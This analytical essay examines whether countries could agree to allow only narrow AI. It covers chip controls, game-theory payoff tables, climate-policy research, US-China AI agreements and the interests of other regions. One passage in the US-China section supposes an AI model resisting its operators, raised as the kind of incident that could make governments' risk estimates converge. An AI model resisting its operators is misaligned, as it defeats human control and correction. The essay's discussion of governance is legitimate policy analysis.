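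A weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Eradicating smallpox was a real example, since the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. The campaign could not succeed until the last natural outbreak ended, in Somalia in 1977.

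A worldwide rule allowing only narrow AI would be close to a weakest-link good. If one country broke the rule and built a general system nobody could control, the other countries' restraint would not protect them. The example is imperfect because having fewer builders still reduces the chance of disaster. If ten countries could build such a system and each had a 5% chance of breaking the rule, the chance that all ten would obey would be about 60%. With only three such countries, it would be 86%.

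Free riding is less of a problem with a sea wall than with the climate, because a resident who neglects her stretch floods her own house. Distrust is the bigger problem, since raising your wall does little good if your neighbour won't raise his. General AI adds another difficulty, because a country that broke a narrow-only rule might expect to become rich and powerful, whereas nobody on the island profits from a low wall. A narrow-only rule belongs in Barrett's separate category of mutual restraint, which covers agreements, such as bans on nuclear tests, in which countries give up something they may want to do.

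### How far control of chips helps

Most countries could not build the most capable general AI, because they could not get the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and American companies design them. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments agreed, they could deny the chips to nearly everyone else. A worldwide restriction would then depend mainly on these three governments and on China, which makes less advanced chips of its own, rather than on almost 200 countries.

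Developers can also rent chips they can't buy. On 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in America are exempt. Inspectors enforcing a rule that allowed only narrow AI would have to know what customers were running in each data centre as well as where the chips had gone.

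Controls on chips would probably only delay dangerous AI systems. If a dangerous system took 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halved that number every year, it would take about 3,000 after five years, few enough for smugglers to supply. The governments with the most control over chips also have a lot to lose from a ban, since chips and AI are among their most valuable industries.

### A game between two countries

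Suppose countries A and B can each either build general AI or allow only narrow tools. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If both build it, each gains $10 trillion. If only one builds it, that country gains $20 trillion and the other loses $10 trillion because it falls behind commercially and militarily.

Building also endangers both countries. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if one of them builds and 1.5% if both do, and each government counts every percentage point as a loss of $10 trillion. The figures are invented to illustrate what the outcome depends on. Each cell gives A's result and then B's, in trillions of dollars.

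| Chance of catastrophe: 1% or 1.5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |
| **A builds** | +10, −20 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A gains $10 trillion by building. If B builds, A loses $5 trillion by building too, but $20 trillion by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. Both build, and each ends up $5 trillion worse off than if neither had. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could keep both countries from building only if each expected to lose more from cheating than the $10 trillion it would gain.

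Now make the danger three times as great, so that it is 3% with one builder and 4.5% with two.

| Chance of catastrophe: 3% or 4.5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −40, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −40 | −35, −35 |

If B holds back, A now loses $10 trillion by building, so it prefers to hold back too. But if B builds, A still does slightly better by building. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two sensible governments could keep to an agreement indefinitely, or both could build because each expected the other to. With these figures, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will, so the treaty would need good inspectors more than heavy penalties.

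The same payoffs produce a different game at each level of danger, as long as a second builder always adds half as much danger as the first.

| Chance of catastrophe if one country builds | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67% | Builds, and both are better off than if neither had |
| 0.67% to 2% | Builds whatever the other does, and both are worse off (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 2% to 4% | Holds back if it expects the other to (assurance game) |
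| Above 4% | Holds back even if the other builds |

These thresholds depend on how much a government cares about the danger. By the usual way of valuing lives, avoiding each percentage point of danger is worth about $34 trillion to Americans. At that value, if the danger from a single builder exceeded about 1.2%, the United States should hold back whatever its rival did. A president who thinks mainly about the next election might use a much lower value.

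Governments act on how dangerous they believe general AI to be. If government A puts the danger at 3% and government B puts it at 1%, B will build general AI regardless of what A does. A knows this, so it builds too, although it would have kept to an agreement with a government that shared its estimate. Persuading the other side that the danger is real can therefore matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

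### The lesson of climate policy

The game assumes that governments decide partly by watching each other. Political scientists disagree about whether governments behave this way even on climate change, the standard example of free riding between countries.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites to review the evidence that free riding shapes climate policy. They found the evidence weak for such an influential theory, and concluded that in many important cases it did not support the strongest claims about free riding. They think conflict within each country, between those who would gain and those who would lose from climate policy, better explains what governments do. Some well-known events fit their view. Finland, Norway and Sweden were taxing carbon by 1991, before any climate treaty existed. When President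 Trump announced in 2017 that America would leave the Paris climate agreement, no other country followed.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that these tests cannot settle the matter. Aklin and Mildenberger looked for two signs of free riding: governments matching each other's policies, and governments doing nothing until a treaty stops others from free riding. Kennard and Schnakenberg argue that the standard models predict neither.

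If cutting a tonne of emissions saves the world $100, and a large country gets $15 of that, the country should make every cut that costs less than $15 a tonne. This holds with or without a treaty, and whatever its neighbours do. The country is still free riding, because it doesn't make the cuts that cost between $15 and $100. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *Reply*, nevertheless maintain that empirical evidence for free riding in climate politics is still missing.

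In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) suggests a third explanation, which is that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile. He examined climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries tended to pass more laws after others had done so, whereas free riders should do less when others do more. He estimates that when the number of laws passed elsewhere doubles, a country is about 19 percentage points more likely to pass at least one the following year. He cautions that these are correlations, and that something else, such as cheaper solar panels, could have encouraged many countries at once.

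If governments learn about AI in this way, some might copy a country that prospered while allowing only narrow tools, but more would copy one that grew rich on general AI.

The way a government words its offer may matter too. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges by one country raised support for action in others. This complicates efforts to restrict AI, because the offer that makes sense in an assurance game is conditional, "we will stop if you stop".

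Governments probably fear their rivals more over AI than over climate policy. Germany can cut its emissions without France becoming a military threat, but a country that gives up general AI may fear that a rival will use it to design weapons or break into computers. But Aklin and Mildenberger's main point still applies, since a government will not sign a treaty that its own AI companies can block, however trustworthy the other side is.

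### The argument from competition with China

In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He added that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, America would lose the race, which would threaten every American. WKAR reported that he supports guardrails but thinks companies should police themselves. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

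Johnson has a good case against America stopping alone if the danger is small, or if China would build general AI whatever America did. His case doesn't apply to both countries stopping together, which Senator Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate. It also works only if China could catch up during the moratorium. If America were nine months ahead, it could pause for six months and still lead, although nobody outside the laboratories can measure such a lead precisely.

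Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, doubts that either the American or the Chinese government would accept an enforceable agreement at present. American officials see no reason to bind their AI industry by treaty when they could regulate it at home if they chose. Chinese officials cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A treaty might avoid the Chinese objection by having inspectors count chips and measure electricity use instead, but that would be enough only to enforce a cap on computing power, not a rule about how general an AI system can be.

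A government that put the race with China first would guard its advantage in chips closely, and the Trump administration has done so only sometimes. HeadTopics reports that Trump put off tougher limits before his November trip to China, saying he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained about delays in restricting other Nvidia chips.

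This resembles the conflicts Aklin and Mildenberger describe, because Nvidia earns money from exports and its interests conflict with those of officials who want to contain China. The new rule on data centres abroad is evidence on the other side. It took effect on the day the two presidents met, and according to HeadTopics, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington pressed ahead. Fear of China clearly influences American policy, but commercial interests also affect when the government acts on that fear.

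### What America and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that exceed human ability.

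Bessent set out its aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

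Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two discussed superintelligence without defining it.

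Nothing in these accounts limits what either country may build. The military promise concerns how armed forces use AI, and a country could keep it with a general system as easily as with a narrow one. The promise is also hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for a human order.

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods may do more good than their modest wording suggests. If Chinese officials learned that an American model had resisted its operators, and then saw one of their own do the same, the two governments' estimates of the danger might converge. In the game between A and B, restraint was impossible without that convergence. But a government that expects its rival to exploit bad news has a reason to keep its worst incidents secret.

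### Europe, Britain, the Gulf and India

The European Union has the most ambitious AI law of any large economy. In July 2026 it postponed the law's duties for "high-risk" AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, whether the software is narrow or general, so the delay is weak evidence about Europe's willingness to restrict general AI.

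A separate part of the EU's law, on general models, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose "systemic" risks and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold but would stop work above it, which the EU allows.

Chatham House attributes Europe's retreat from regulation to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and the desire for growth. France and Germany had earlier lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules on general models, citing competitiveness. Each had a promising start-up at the time, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Europe's worry about falling behind is hard to separate from the interests of particular European companies.

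Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Chatham House says the government has concentrated instead on attracting American investment. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Britain could pass such a law without waiting for other countries, since it would mostly require tests and disclosure. A British ban on general AI would achieve little on its own, because the main developers could keep working in California.

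The Gulf states are investing in general AI as they once invested in oil. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain. A rule allowing only narrow AI would leave both governments with expensive data centres and less use for them. They could object, but they depend on American chips, so the United States could enforce the rule by refusing export licences.

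India has more competing interests. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion for computing power, start-ups and Indian-made models, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion data-centre hub in Andhra Pradesh. Yet Indian technology firms employ more than five million people, many of whom write or maintain software for foreign clients, and general AI can already do some of that work. An Indian government might welcome a cap on future systems if those workers organised before the data-centre owners became too powerful.

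### What poorer countries would lose

Most poor countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI, so a ban on building it would not take business from them, but they would lose AI systems they might have bought or been given. Africa has about three doctors for every 10,000 people, less than a tenth of Europe's rate. A health worker in a remote clinic might use one general assistant to interpret symptoms, translate a leaflet and order supplies. Separate narrow tools could cover much of this, but somebody would have to build each one, often in languages where there is little profit to be made.

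Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept more danger than richer ones, so a treaty that seems prudent in the United States might not seem worthwhile in Nigeria. Chatham House finds that many poorer countries care more about access to computing power, data and infrastructure than about writing their own AI rules. Middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI industry, have also become less keen on strict rules because they fear being left out.

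The Philippine government might view restrictions on general AI differently, because more than a million Filipinos work in call centres and similar services. General AI threatens those jobs, though narrow tools do too.

Rich countries could offer something in return, as they did when they helped poorer ones replace CFCs. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully if they promise not to make weapons with it. The equivalent for AI would be to share narrow medical and farming tools, and the computing power to run them, with countries that agreed not to build general AI.

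The comparison is also a poor fit by the essay's own account. Nuclear energy needs particular materials that inspectors can trace, while "AI" covers a vast range of software. Governments also created the nuclear agency while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced nothing comparable. Chatham House likewise thinks durable international rules may come only after a crisis.

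Blomquist and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which safety rules begin at home and spread, as they did for nuclear power, aviation and food. But making a country's reactors safer protects its citizens at once, even if no other country does the same, while a domestic ban on general AI gives them little protection until the other countries that could build it ban it too. A country therefore has less reason to go first in banning general AI.

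Just Security noted, while the EU's AI law was still a draft, that no major jurisdiction had banned general AI. None appears to have done so since, and no national government appears to have endorsed a rule allowing only narrow AI. The closest a large group of governments has come is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the EU and 28 countries, including America and China, recognised that the most capable general models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but set no limit on what anyone could build.
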